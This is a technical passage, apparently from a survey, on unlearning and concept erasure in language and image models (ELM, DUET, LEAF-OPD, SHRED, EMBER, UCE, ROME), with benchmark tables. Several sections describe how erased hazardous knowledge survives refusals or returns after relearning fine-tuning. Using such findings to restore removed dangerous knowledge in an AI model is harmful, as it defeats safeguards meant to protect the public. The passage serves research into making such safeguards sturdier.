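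The paper does not explain the difference. Before erasure, Zephyr-7B scored only 19 points above guessing in cybersecurity, compared with 39 in biology, so its cybersecurity score had less room to fall. More fragile knowledge may also be lost after almost any change to the model. Gandikota and colleagues also saw that biology took longer to erase. In both subjects, accuracy dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then declined slowly.

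RMU also pushes towards a random vector, though in the model's activations, and it lowered the biology score to 30.5%. The biology result therefore doesn't prove that erasure needs a meaningful target either. Random vectors may have failed in ELM as much because of where the noise was added as because the contrast was missing.

The same table casts doubt on perplexity as a measure of fluency. The version with a random erasing target scored 10.9, as good as the full method, although Gandikota and colleagues call its outputs glaringly incoherent. With both parts random, the score improved to 9.5, yet in the paper's example the model repeated one meaningless word with rising numbers between the copies. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity without making sense. This also makes it hard to interpret Llama3-8B's fall in perplexity from 9.1 to 4.5 after erasure. High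 values such as RMU's 24.8 still point to a real problem.

### Signs of the knowledge inside the model

A model could answer multiple-choice questions wrongly and still represent the right answers internally. Gandikota and colleagues tested for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct option from a model's activations at a given layer. After ELM, the probes did little better than guessing at every layer, in both biology and cybersecurity. The same was true after RMU, but after RepNoise the probes could still detect some of the knowledge, especially in cybersecurity.

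Gandikota and colleagues also measured the size of the activations on forget text. Both ELM and RMU produced abnormal sizes in the early layers. With RMU these persisted through the rest of the network, but with ELM they returned to normal in the middle layers. They suggest that this is why models trained with ELM write more fluently, since the later layers, which turn the activations into words, receive input of a normal size.

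The probes are better evidence than the quiz alone, since similar classifiers had exposed knowledge that WHP's own tests missed. But a probe shows only what a model computes on a given question. ELM changes four of Zephyr-7B's layers and leaves the other layers' weights unchanged, so facts could remain stored in those layers even if the altered ones no longer send the signals needed to retrieve them. Testing whether the knowledge is gone or just not retrieved requires trying to recover it. The paper reports one kind of attempt, an automated search for adversarial prompts, which failed.

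### A role-played novice

Gandikota and colleagues call ELM principled because it defines what the erased model should do, whereas RMU disrupts the activations without specifying what the model should write instead. The contrast is fair, since ELM's formula does describe a distribution over text, but that may not be the distribution of a model without the knowledge.

When a prompt asks a language model to continue as a novice, the model imitates what it has learned about how novices write, including that they admit confusion, make jokes and wander off the subject. A model not trained on any text about virology would instead try to answer by guessing, as Liu and colleagues' comparison model did about authors absent from its training data.

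The classifier has the same weakness because it estimates whether a passage fits an expert or a novice, and tone is good evidence of that. A chatty style can make factually correct text look less expert. ELM's target rewards any such difference, and at η = 500 it rewards the largest difference at each position. The formula doesn't separate style from knowledge, although the WMDP scores show that ELM removes more than an expert's tone.

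The paper's sample answers suggest that some of the role-play ends up in the erased model. A question about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus led to a passage on computer viruses that raises the question of what "the novice writer" knows and ends with a video game. Asked about Metasploit, a tool for testing computer security, the model wrote as a hopeless beginner at coding whose husband suggests therapy. A question about an infection that can return after treatment produced a first-person account of herpes, alcohol and debt, and one about virus genetics produced a list of inspirational quotations with doubtful attributions.

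The stock sentence in the fluency loss partly explains these answers, since several switch explicitly to a more cheerful subject. It does not obviously explain the answer that mentions a beginner at coding. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that outputs lack relevance "in a few cases", but none of these four samples answers its question. The erased model still handled unrelated requests normally, such as naming the moons of Mars and writing a recipe for chocolate cake.

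Irrelevant answers may be acceptable if the only aim is to withhold dangerous knowledge, but they fall short of seamlessness, and a user can tell from them fairly easily which subjects were erased. A stricter test would compare ELM with a model trained without the forget text, but for a subject as broad as biology, that model would have to be trained from scratch.

The derivation does not determine c+, so the user has to choose a replacement, as in concept ablation. On the project's website, Gandikota and colleagues give "expert in biology" as an alternative to "novice in bioweapons". Both fit the formula, but "expert in biology" should lead towards competent answers about neighbouring science, and "novice in bioweapons" towards ignorance of the subject.

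## Prompted ignorance as the teacher

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) builds its target from an amplified contrast between an expert prompt and a novice prompt. Several methods from 2026 drop the contrast. They instruct the original model not to know something, and train a copy to make the same predictions without the instruction:

target(token) = P(token | instruction, text so far)

The prompted teacher's distribution is still a self-conditioned target, but it has no ratio and no guidance strength. Because the model actually produces this distribution, the probabilities of rare tokens cannot rise sharply as they can under negative guidance, but the student can hardly do better than the prompted teacher. Newer chat models follow such negative instructions much better than the models that Schick and colleagues used in 2021. However, an instruction works only while it stays in the prompt,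 and another prompt can override it, whereas training moves its effect into the weights.

### Copying the start of an answer

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) puts a prefix in front of each question to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, describing an assistant that is supposed to unlearn Harry Potter and answer as if it never knew the books. Claude Sonnet 4 refined the wording over several rounds. The frozen model with the prefix is the teacher, and the student sees only the question.

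DUET compares teacher and student at a single position, the first token of the answer. It takes the K tokens with the highest teacher logits and minimises

L = Σ ℓ( g_student(token | question), g_teacher(token | prefix, question) )

where the sum runs over those K tokens, g is a raw logit and ℓ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones. Zhong and colleagues set K to 1,000.

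The student trains on 100 questions about the books and 100 unrelated ones. The teacher keeps its prefix for both sets because an instruction about Harry Potter should barely change its answers to unrelated questions. The same loss therefore erases knowledge of the books and preserves other knowledge. The method needs no passages to forget, correct answers or written refusals. Its Harry Potter questions total 1,319 tokens, compared with about 1.44 million in the novels.

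The table compares DUET with three methods that train on answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the true answers less likely relative to the original model. FLAT trains the model away from the true answer and towards a stock reply. Refusal training fine-tunes on written refusals. The first two columns of numbers give ROUGE-L, the overlap in word order between the model's answer and the correct one, as a percentage.

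| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Harry Potter answers | Other answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the prefix (the teacher) | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| FLAT | 0.6 | 58.3 | 58.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| Refusal training | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

DUET nearly matched its teacher. It erased less on two other models, lowering the score from 50.4 to 24.6 on Mistral-7B and from 31.9 to 16.7 on Qwen2.5-3B.

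Zhong and colleagues attribute the results to the richer signal that a thousand logits provide compared with one refusal word. Their tests only partly support this. With K = 1, the Harry Potter score was just as low, at 5.7, but the score for other answers fell to 63.2. The extra logits therefore seem to protect other knowledge more than they help erasure.

The wording of the prefix greatly affected the results. With a short instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter, the Harry Potter score was 10.1. With an instruction to refuse every question, it was 25.6, and the score for other answers also fell, to 50.5. Even the irrelevant instruction "Shorten your answer" lowered the Harry Potter score from 40.0 to 27.6, so some of the measured forgetting may come from a change in answer style.

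For hazardous knowledge, DUET trained Zephyr-7B on 200 questions per subject. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 63.7% to 29.4% in biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% in cybersecurity, while accuracy on MMLU did not fall. The WMDP scores are about as low as ELM's on the same model, and DUET used far less training material. But a multiple-choice question can be answered with a single letter at the start of the reply, the only position DUET trains, so the test is weak evidence of what the model could write further on.

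### Letting the student answer first

A student that has learned only how to begin a refusal has had no practice at stopping once it has begun a factual answer. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, give it that practice. The student writes a complete answer y to a question x, without any special instruction. The frozen teacher then reads the same answer with a private instruction c in front of it, such as an order to refuse, and predicts every token in turn. The student trains to match these predictions:

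L_forget = E[ (1/T) Σ_t KL( P_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ P_student(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here T is the length of the answer and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. For retain questions, the loss is the same except that the teacher gets no instruction.

Researchers call this on-policy distillation because the current student model generates the training text. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is on-policy in the same sense, but ELM's erasing loss is not.

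*CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares training on fixed answers with training on the student's own answers, using models that read images and answer in text. Before erasure, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 59.2% of multiple-choice questions about the invented people to be erased. Training on fixed answers lowered this only to 57.0%, while training on the student's own answers lowered it to 11.2%. Both versions gave more weight to tokens that depend on the person's identity, which Ding and colleagues found by replacing the face and name in the input and checking which words in the answer became less likely. With equal weights for all tokens, accuracy was 24.0%.

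### Why the instruction fades

The central finding in *LEAF-OPD* is that a teacher can refuse perfectly on its own and still give the student almost no useful correction. One test question asks where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Under the private instruction, the teacher politely refuses, but the student's answer begins with the author's name and then gives his birthplace as Kuwait City. When the teacher is given this answer, its correction is strong at the first token but quickly disappears. By the city name, the teacher predicts the fact much as it would without the instruction.

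Pang and colleagues measure this by running the teacher twice on a factual answer from the original model, with and without the instruction:

Δ_t = log P(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

A negative Δ_t means that the instruction makes the factual token less likely. The Supervision Signal is the average of −Δ_t over the whole answer (SS₁) or only its second half (SS₀.₅). A teacher counts as good if both averages exceed 1 across the forget questions, which means that the instruction divides the probability of a factual token by a geometric average of more than e (about 2.7).

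Suppose a factual answer has ten tokens. The instruction lowers the first token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001, so Δ₁ is −6.8. It lowers the probability of each of the other nine only from 0.99 to 0.98, so Δ is −0.01 for each. Then SS₁ is 0.69 and SS₀.₅ is 0.01, so the teacher fails both tests even though it would almost never start the answer itself.

The implicit classifier behind guidance explains the pattern. By Bayes' rule,

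P(y_t | c, x, y_<t) / P(y_t | x, y_<t) = P(c | x, y_≤t) / P(c | x, y_<t)

The logarithm of the left side is Δ_t. The right side is the factor by which token t changes the probability that the instruction is in force. If an answer starts with the author's name instead of a refusal, that is already strong evidence that the instruction is not in force. Further factual words add little to that evidence, so their Δ is close to zero. As the answer grows, the text already written comes to influence the next token more than the instruction does.

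The same effect may help explain why ELM needs such a high guidance strength. Its training passages are expert prose from the start, so switching between a novice prefix and an expert one can have little effect on the prediction of the next word. A large exponent magnifies whatever difference remains.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the problem in models that take images as input. If the student has already written part of an erased name, a teacher instructed to be ignorant tends to complete it, and so teaches the name again. The paper's method, FASD, blocks this by setting the teacher's probability for the name's tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 5.0% of multiple-choice questions about the erased people correctly with the block, compared with 16.7% without it.

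### Repairing the teacher

Pang and colleagues instead train the teacher to refuse more persistently before distillation starts. For the TOFU benchmark, 20 made-up questions and answers about other fictional people were enough. For news articles, they used 100 records. In half of the erasure examples, they put up to 20 tokens of the true continuation before the refusal, so the teacher learns to stop in the middle of a memorised passage.

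This preparation does not erase anything by itself. Without the private instruction, the repaired teacher still reproduced the TOFU answers targeted for erasure with a ROUGE-L of 93.2%, compared with 0.3% for the student after distillation. When Pang and colleagues distilled from an unrepaired teacher, the student scored 73.6% on Llama2-7B and 55.4% on Qwen3-8B.

Those two failures also depend on the direction of the KL divergence. The formula above is the forward direction, but the main experiments used the reverse, KL(P_student ‖ P_teacher). For the logit z of one token, with student probability s and teacher probability p, the gradients are

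forward: s − p

reverse: s [ log(s/p) − KL(P_student ‖ P_teacher) ]

If the teacher gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.0001, the forward gradient is about −0.95. If the student is also nearly certain of a factual word to which the teacher gives 0.01, the reverse gradient for the refusal is about −0.0014, roughly 700 times weaker. When the teacher corrects only the first one or two tokens, weakening those corrections this much leaves little training signal. Training in the forward direction with the unrepaired teacher lowered the scores to 3.9% and 0.3% but also reduced general ability. With a repaired teacher, either direction worked.

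Pang and colleagues also tried training on the first token alone, as DUET does. On Llama2-7B this left scores of 91.7% in the reverse direction and 44.9% in the forward direction. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that extending DUET to whole answers erased no more than training on the first token alone and lowered MMLU by more than five points. Three differences may account for the disagreement. DUET matches raw logits, whose gradient does not vanish when the student's probability is tiny. The later tokens in its test followed the teacher's own answer, usually a refusal already under way, so they did not train the student to break off a factual answer. The TOFU models had memorised their answers almost word for word, whereas DUET's model had learned Harry Potter less precisely.

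### How much LEAF-OPD erases

Pang and colleagues tested erasure on three kinds of knowledge. On TOFU they erased two of the 200 invented authors. On RWKU they erased real celebrities, using training questions written by another language model. On MUSE-News they erased news articles and then asked questions about them. The table gives ROUGE-based scores as percentages. The "Never trained" column shows scores for a comparison model trained without the erased material.

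| Test | Erased, before | Erased, after | Never trained | Other knowledge, before | Other knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 98.5 | 0.3 | 40.8 | 98.2 | 93.8 |
| TOFU, Qwen3-8B | 93.3 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 91.4 | 67.6 |
| RWKU, Llama3-8B | 76.9 | 16.0 | – | 87.6 | 77.1 |
| MUSE-News, Llama2-7B | 63.9 | 25.6 | 33.1 | 55.2 | 32.5 |

On TOFU with Llama2-7B, the closest competing method was ordinary training on replies such as "I don't know", which left 17.5% of the erased knowledge. An instruction in the prompt, without training, left 59.2%. On RWKU, the best competing method was ReRULE, which uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals. It left 24.2% of the erased knowledge and 74.1% of the rest. LEAF-OPD erased more of what it was meant to erase and kept more of the rest.

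The result is weaker for news articles, where FLAT erased more (13.6% remained) and kept almost as much other knowledge (31.8%). The loss on Qwen3-8B is also considerable, although the benchmark's combined measure of general ability did not fall. Training that model took 20 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for methods that do not generate answers.

### Self-distillation without an instruction

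*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) avoids the fading problem by not using an instruction. Its teacher is the original model reading an unaltered forget passage, with some of the model's predictions edited.

The method relies on a regularity in text. In a memorised passage, names, dates and unusual facts tend to be less probable than the connecting words around them, even if all the probabilities are high. SHRED ranks the tokens of a passage by the probability that the model gives them and marks the lowest half. At each marked position it removes the true token from the teacher's prediction and rescales the rest. Everywhere else it leaves the prediction alone. The student then minimises

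L = Σ_t KL( q_t ‖ P_student(· | x_<t) )

where q_t is the edited or unedited prediction, limited to the teacher's most likely tokens. Who's Harry Potter needed a dictionary from GPT-4 to find the words worth changing, while SHRED finds them from the model's own probabilities. The unedited positions also take the place of retain text.

On MUSE-News, the overlap between the model's continuations and the original articles fell from 58.4% to 20.2%, close to the 20.8% of a model that had never trained on them. Knowledge of other news fell from 55.2% to 38.9%. On RWKU, SHRED reduced recall of the erased people from 80.1 to 27.7 and general ability from 63.5 to 56.5. A cross-entropy method with retain text did slightly better on both (26.5 and 58.2), but on a test with books it erased all the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

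SHRED can erase only what its forget passages contain. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation for WMDP, whose questions cover concepts missing from the accompanying texts. By contrast, an instruction can name a whole subject in a few words.

### Refusing, sounding ignorant and not knowing

"Act as if you never knew" can refer to three different results. A model can refuse to answer. It can claim or imitate ignorance. Or it can predict what a model without the knowledge would predict. *KUDA* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of the last:

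P_unlearned(y | x) ≈ P_retrained(y | x)

where the retrained model has seen all the training data except the forget set.

DUET's prompts aim for different behavior on different benchmarks. The Harry Potter prefix tells the model to feign ignorance, while the WMDP prefixes tell it to refuse, and the cybersecurity prefix also gives the exact sentence to use. LEAF-OPD's instructions call for an apology on TOFU and for "I don't know" on RWKU. None of these prompts tells the model to guess as a retrained model would.

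That guess looks quite different. The retrained models in the LEAF-OPD tests scored about 40% on questions about authors they had never encountered, because they still wrote a sentence of the right form with some of the right words. A score of 0.3% is therefore a sign of refusal, and says little about whether the knowledge has gone. TOFU also has a statistical test of whether a model's probabilities for true and false answers match the retrained model's. LEAF-OPD got a p-value of 0.014 on Llama2-7B after erasing two authors and about 10⁻¹⁷ after erasing twenty, so the two models clearly differ. (Part of the drop is due to the larger number of questions, which makes any difference easier to detect.)

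Hu and colleagues give the example of Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author born on June 9, 1951. Asked for his birth date, the retrained model confidently gives a wrong date, August 12, 1971, while a model trained on refusals declines to answer. SHRED gives March 25, 1951, which has the same form as the retrained model's answer. Hu and colleagues count the birth date as forgotten, but the year is still correct.

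Prompting is a poor way to reproduce the retrained model's behaviour, because a model playing an ignorant character still has its knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that open-weight models used information in most replies that their characters could not have perceived, although most of these models could correctly identify what a character perceived. Most of the proprietary models used only what their characters could have perceived. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models playing less educated people make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than real people do.

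Training a model to act ignorant can leave the knowledge in place. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) found that models fine-tuned to forget a fact on request still produced the answer in their internal layers, and only the final layer replaced it with a statement that the model had forgotten.

Chen and colleagues tested most directly whether a model that refuses to answer has also lost the knowledge. FASD trains refusals with a prompted teacher and uses a separate loss to lower the probability of the true answer. When they removed the separate loss, the model still refused well in open conversation, scoring 4.1 out of 5. But when it had to choose one of four options, it picked the right one 50% of the time, twice the rate of guessing. With both losses, it did so 15.8% of the time. Because a score below chance could itself help reveal the answer, they checked whether someone could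 exploit it by always choosing an option the model ranked lower. The best such rule was right 30% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. However, accuracy on the benchmark's separate test questions fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, so the model seems to have kept much of the knowledge those questions test.

The best result depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues want a model that has lost the knowledge and says so, because a retrained model's confident guess misleads the user. A refusal is clear to the user but reveals what the developers erased. For dangerous knowledge, a refusal while the facts remain in the model is the least safe of the three results.

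### Why image models lack this teacher

Diffusion models also take text prompts, so one could try the same approach with images. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told models to forget everything about Vincent van Gogh, for example, and then, in the same prompt, asked for a picture of him. The models still drew Van Gogh or painted in his style. Rewriting the request to exclude anything associated with him did not help either.

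They traced the failure through two stages. The first is the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which encodes a request to forget Van Gogh mostly as a mention of Van Gogh. Across ten concepts, the instruction to forget reduced the similarity between the encoded prompt and a plain description of the concept by only 0.045, leaving it about as high as for a prompt that repeated the concept's name. Deleting the name reduced the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" made almost no difference.

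The small change then disappeared during denoising. The cross-attention layers responded to the words of the instruction, but the share of attention on the concept's name fell by only about 0.004 on average. In the finished images, similarity to the concept changed by less than 0.001. So the instruction has little effect from the start in these models, whereas in a language model its effect starts strong and fades as the answer gets longer.

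Copying such a teacher would train the student to keep drawing the concept. Image methods therefore have to get their target another way, as ESD and concept ablation do. Zhang and colleagues tested only a few models with CLIP-style encoders, and caution that the result may not hold for image models that process prompts differently.

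## Where the prompt enters: image models and language models compared

Stable Diffusion encodes the prompt with a separate text encoder, which keeps it from following an instruction to forget Van Gogh but also gives erasure methods a convenient place to intervene. Everything the user types affects the image through that encoder and the cross-attention layers, so an edit there can break the link between a name and a picture. A language model has no separate component for the prompt and processes the question, the recalled fact and the answer through the same layers as one sequence of tokens.

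This could explain why Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) needs only a concept's name, while Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) needs thousands of passages and an extra loss to protect other knowledge. But image models can reach a concept in more than one way, and language models also have bottlenecks.

### A prompt's path through Stable Diffusion

Suppose a user asks for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector c. It runs once, and the vectors stay the same through all the denoising steps. Each cross-attention layer multiplies every vector by two matrices to get a key and a value:

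k = W_k c

v = W_v c

Each region of the partly denoised image supplies a query q. The layer compares the queries with the keys, computing softmax(q kᵀ) to weight every pair of region and token, then adds the values to each region in proportion to these weights. The key for "Gogh" therefore affects where in the picture the token acts, and its value affects what it contributes there. Gandikota and colleagues call these layers a gateway to the prompt.

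An image model's text encoder is separate enough from the rest of the model that it can be reused in other models. Kim and Qi point out that a CLIP encoder trained to erase a concept also works in other image models that use CLIP, although this training requires a large, carefully prepared dataset.

### Rewriting the gateway in one calculation

Because keys and values are just matrix products, changing what a name means to the image network is a problem in linear algebra. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solved it without any training. Their method, UCE, takes a list E of concepts to erase, each with a replacement c*, and a list P of concepts to preserve. For each key or value matrix it finds the new matrix W that minimises

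Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The sum over E makes the erased name produce the output its replacement used to produce, while the sum over P keeps the other outputs as they were. For an artist, the replacement is a word such as "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. This applies concept ablation's idea of an anchor to a single matrix instead of the whole network's prediction.

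The objective is quadratic in W, so its minimum is where the gradient is zero:

W (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ) = Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives W. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the embedding space. *TIME*, an earlier editing method, ensured that it exists by adding a penalty λ‖W − W_old‖² on any change to the matrix. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a successor to UCE that makes the edited matrix sparse, also includes a term that guarantees the inverse exists.

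In a toy version, each text vector has two numbers, the output is one number, and W_old is (5, 2). Replacing Van Gogh with "art" while preserving Monet gives W = (1, 5).

| Concept | Text vector | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (erased) | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Monet (preserved) | (0.6, 0.8) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Cézanne (on neither list) | (0.8, 0.6) | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| "art" (on neither list) | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 |

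The edit works exactly as intended on the two listed artists, but it also changes Cézanne and even "art". The vectors in a real model are much longer, so an edit can satisfy more constraints at once, though still only a limited number.

Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put the rest on the preserve list. With 100 artists erased, FID on everyday captions was 15.09, close to the unedited model's 14.49. With 500 erased, it was 72.40. They suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Another possible explanation comes from linear algebra. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers per text vector, so no matrix can satisfy 1,000 independent constraints exactly, and sending hundreds of different names to the same output probably distorts everything nearby.

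UCE erased single objects more completely than ESD-u, which leaves cross-attention unchanged, and did less damage to other objects. After UCE, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, compared with 12.6% after ESD-u. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8% of images, compared with 63.2%. Churches were still recognised in more than half of images after ESD erased them, but in 8.4% after UCE. The whole UCE edit takes less than a minute.

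### Other routes to the same picture

The object test favours UCE because every prompt in it names the object. The ranking reversed for nudity, where UCE reduced detections on the 4,703 benchmark prompts by 49% and ESD-u by 64% (less than the 83% in ESD's own paper). Like ESD-x, UCE changes only cross-attention, so the other image layers can still produce nudity when the prompt does not name it.

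Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing to find which parts of a model matter for matching the picture to the prompt. They added noise to the vector for a word such as "Van Gogh" so that the picture no longer matched, then restored the normal activations of one layer at a time and checked whether the match came back. In the denoising network, many layers could restore it, and which ones depended on whether the word described a style, an object, a colour or an action. Most were self-attention and convolutional layers, and restoring cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect.

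In the text encoder, by contrast, they found that only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the name, could restore the picture. Editing that layer alone removed styles and objects in under a second, with results comparable to those of ESD and concept ablation.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found this narrow point in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which use one CLIP encoder, but not in SD-XL, which combines two, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of encoder, T5.

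The same paper did find some support for targeting cross-attention. The researchers gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name, while the others received the full prompt. Changing the prompt for 3 of the 70 cross-attention layers in SD-XL, or 2 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, was enough to remove a style.

The two results are compatible because a layer can be necessary for a concept without being sufficient to restore it. Tracing tests whether one layer can restore the concept when the rest of the network has a corrupted prompt, while swapping tests whether the concept survives when a few layers lack its name. DeepFloyd was again an exception, because the layers that mattered varied with the prompt. Those for the British monarch differed from those for the US president.

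### A question's path through a language model

A language model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer adds to it. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward layers, or MLPs, process each position separately. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so any information it retrieves about Beats Music has to reach the position of "by".

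Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how this happens in two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J:

1. In the early layers, the MLPs load the last token of the subject ("Music") with associated facts.
2. The relation ("is owned by") passes to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick the right fact from the subject's position.

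Blocking attention showed that the last position takes in information from the other words before it takes in information from the subject. Blocking its attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut that probability by 35–45%, at earlier layers.

The subject's vector can be converted into a ranking of vocabulary words to show what it contains. By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The model recalls a great deal about the subject before it selects the answer, which at this stage still ranked only about 1,000th on average.

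Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had found a similar pattern using causal tracing, which Basu and colleagues later adapted for images. They added noise to the vectors for a subject such as "Space Needle", so that GPT-2 XL no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored single internal states. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

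Language models have a kind of bottleneck similar to the one in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, since in both, information gathers at the last token of a name.

### Editing a fact and editing a name

Meng and colleagues used the bottleneck to rewrite facts with a method called ROME. It treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k* stands for the subject, averaged over several contexts, and the value v* stands for the new fact. ROME finds the matrix Ŵ that minimises

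‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk* = v*

where K and V hold the keys and values of everything else in the memory. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where C = KKᵀ, estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v* and the old output. This is almost the same calculation as UCE's. David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov worked on both, and the UCE paper derives its formula as a generalisation of ROME's successor, MEMIT. Closed-form editing is therefore not a privilege of models with cross-attention.

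One edit covers more in UCE than in ROME. UCE's target is the old output for "art", which takes one multiplication to compute and replaces everything the artist's name contributes to the picture. ROME has to search for a value v* that makes the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, with a penalty meant to preserve other facts about the tower, such as its height and architect. Erasing the Space Needle completely would need a value that removes every fact about it, including those no one thought to test.

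A language model can also reach the same fact without passing through the edited state. "In which city would you find the Space Needle?" contains the name, so an edit at the name should still apply. But if someone asks which tower Seattle built for the 1962 World's Fair, the model has to produce the name, and recall starts from "Seattle" instead. A question in Russian uses different tokens. In a chain of reasoning, the model can write a clue and then continue from it, because its own text becomes part of the prompt.

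Geva and colleagues also found evidence of storage outside the MLPs. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer.

### Knowledge in the token embeddings

In a language model, the nearest equivalent to the place where the prompt enters an image model is the embedding matrix, which holds one starting vector for every token in the vocabulary. Every mention of "Hogwarts" in the input starts as vectors from this matrix. These vectors already contain some knowledge. Geva and colleagues looked at the 50 words ranked highest for the most informative token of a subject's name, before any layer had processed it, and found that 19% were related to the subject in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J.

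Most erasure methods leave the embeddings alone. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that this helps models relearn what they have lost, and built a method called EMBER to edit them. It collects the tokens from 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and breaks their embeddings down into shared components:

e_t ≈ Σ_i Y_{i,t} z_i

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, each z_i is a direction shared by a small group of tokens, and Y_{i,t} is the amount of it in that token. EMBER keeps the directions that are at least twice as strong in the concept's tokens as in neutral ones, and a language model checks that they really describe the concept. It then subtracts them:

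e_t ← e_t − δ Σ Y_{i,t} z_i

where the sum covers only the concept's directions and δ sets the strength. The edit changes at most 174 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to uranium, with four-option questions. Used alone, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise of matching size to the same tokens lowered accuracy only to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit matters. But 45.8% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so editing these tokens does not fully block access to the knowledge.

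The larger effect appeared when they tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the erased models on paragraphs that discussed the concept but did not contain the answers to the test questions. The table shows Llama's accuracy before and after this relearning. It includes RMU, one of the methods compared with ELM; CRISP, which trains a model to suppress its internal features of the concept; and SNMF, which removes directions from the MLP weights.

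| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The RMU rows are the most informative because both models had equally low accuracy before relearning, yet the one with intact embeddings recovered 47 points and the other 25. The gains were more modest on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, where accuracy after relearning fell from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

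The embeddings alone don't account for the 35% in the last row. In a repeat with five concepts, relearning raised SNMF's score from 45.0% to 54.2% without EMBER and from 31.9% to 40.8% with it. The increases were about the same, so in that repeat EMBER made the erasure more thorough but not obviously harder to reverse.

EMBER can separate two uses of a word. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma still described Prince Harry correctly but responded to a question that mentioned Harry Potter with a request for context. Results were worse for tokens that belong mainly to the erased concept. With Valentine's Day erased, Llama repeated itself in a loop in response to a request for a romantic film.

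Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that the edit also does not carry over to other languages, because it covers only English tokens. The results still depend on the form of the question. With CRISP alone, Gemma answered 2.1% of open questions correctly but 32.9% of multiple-choice ones. Adding EMBER improved erasure on the multiple-choice questions, lowering accuracy to 29.2%, but worsened it on the open ones, raising accuracy to 10.1%.

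### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that if recall concentrates in certain layers, those are the best layers to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer.

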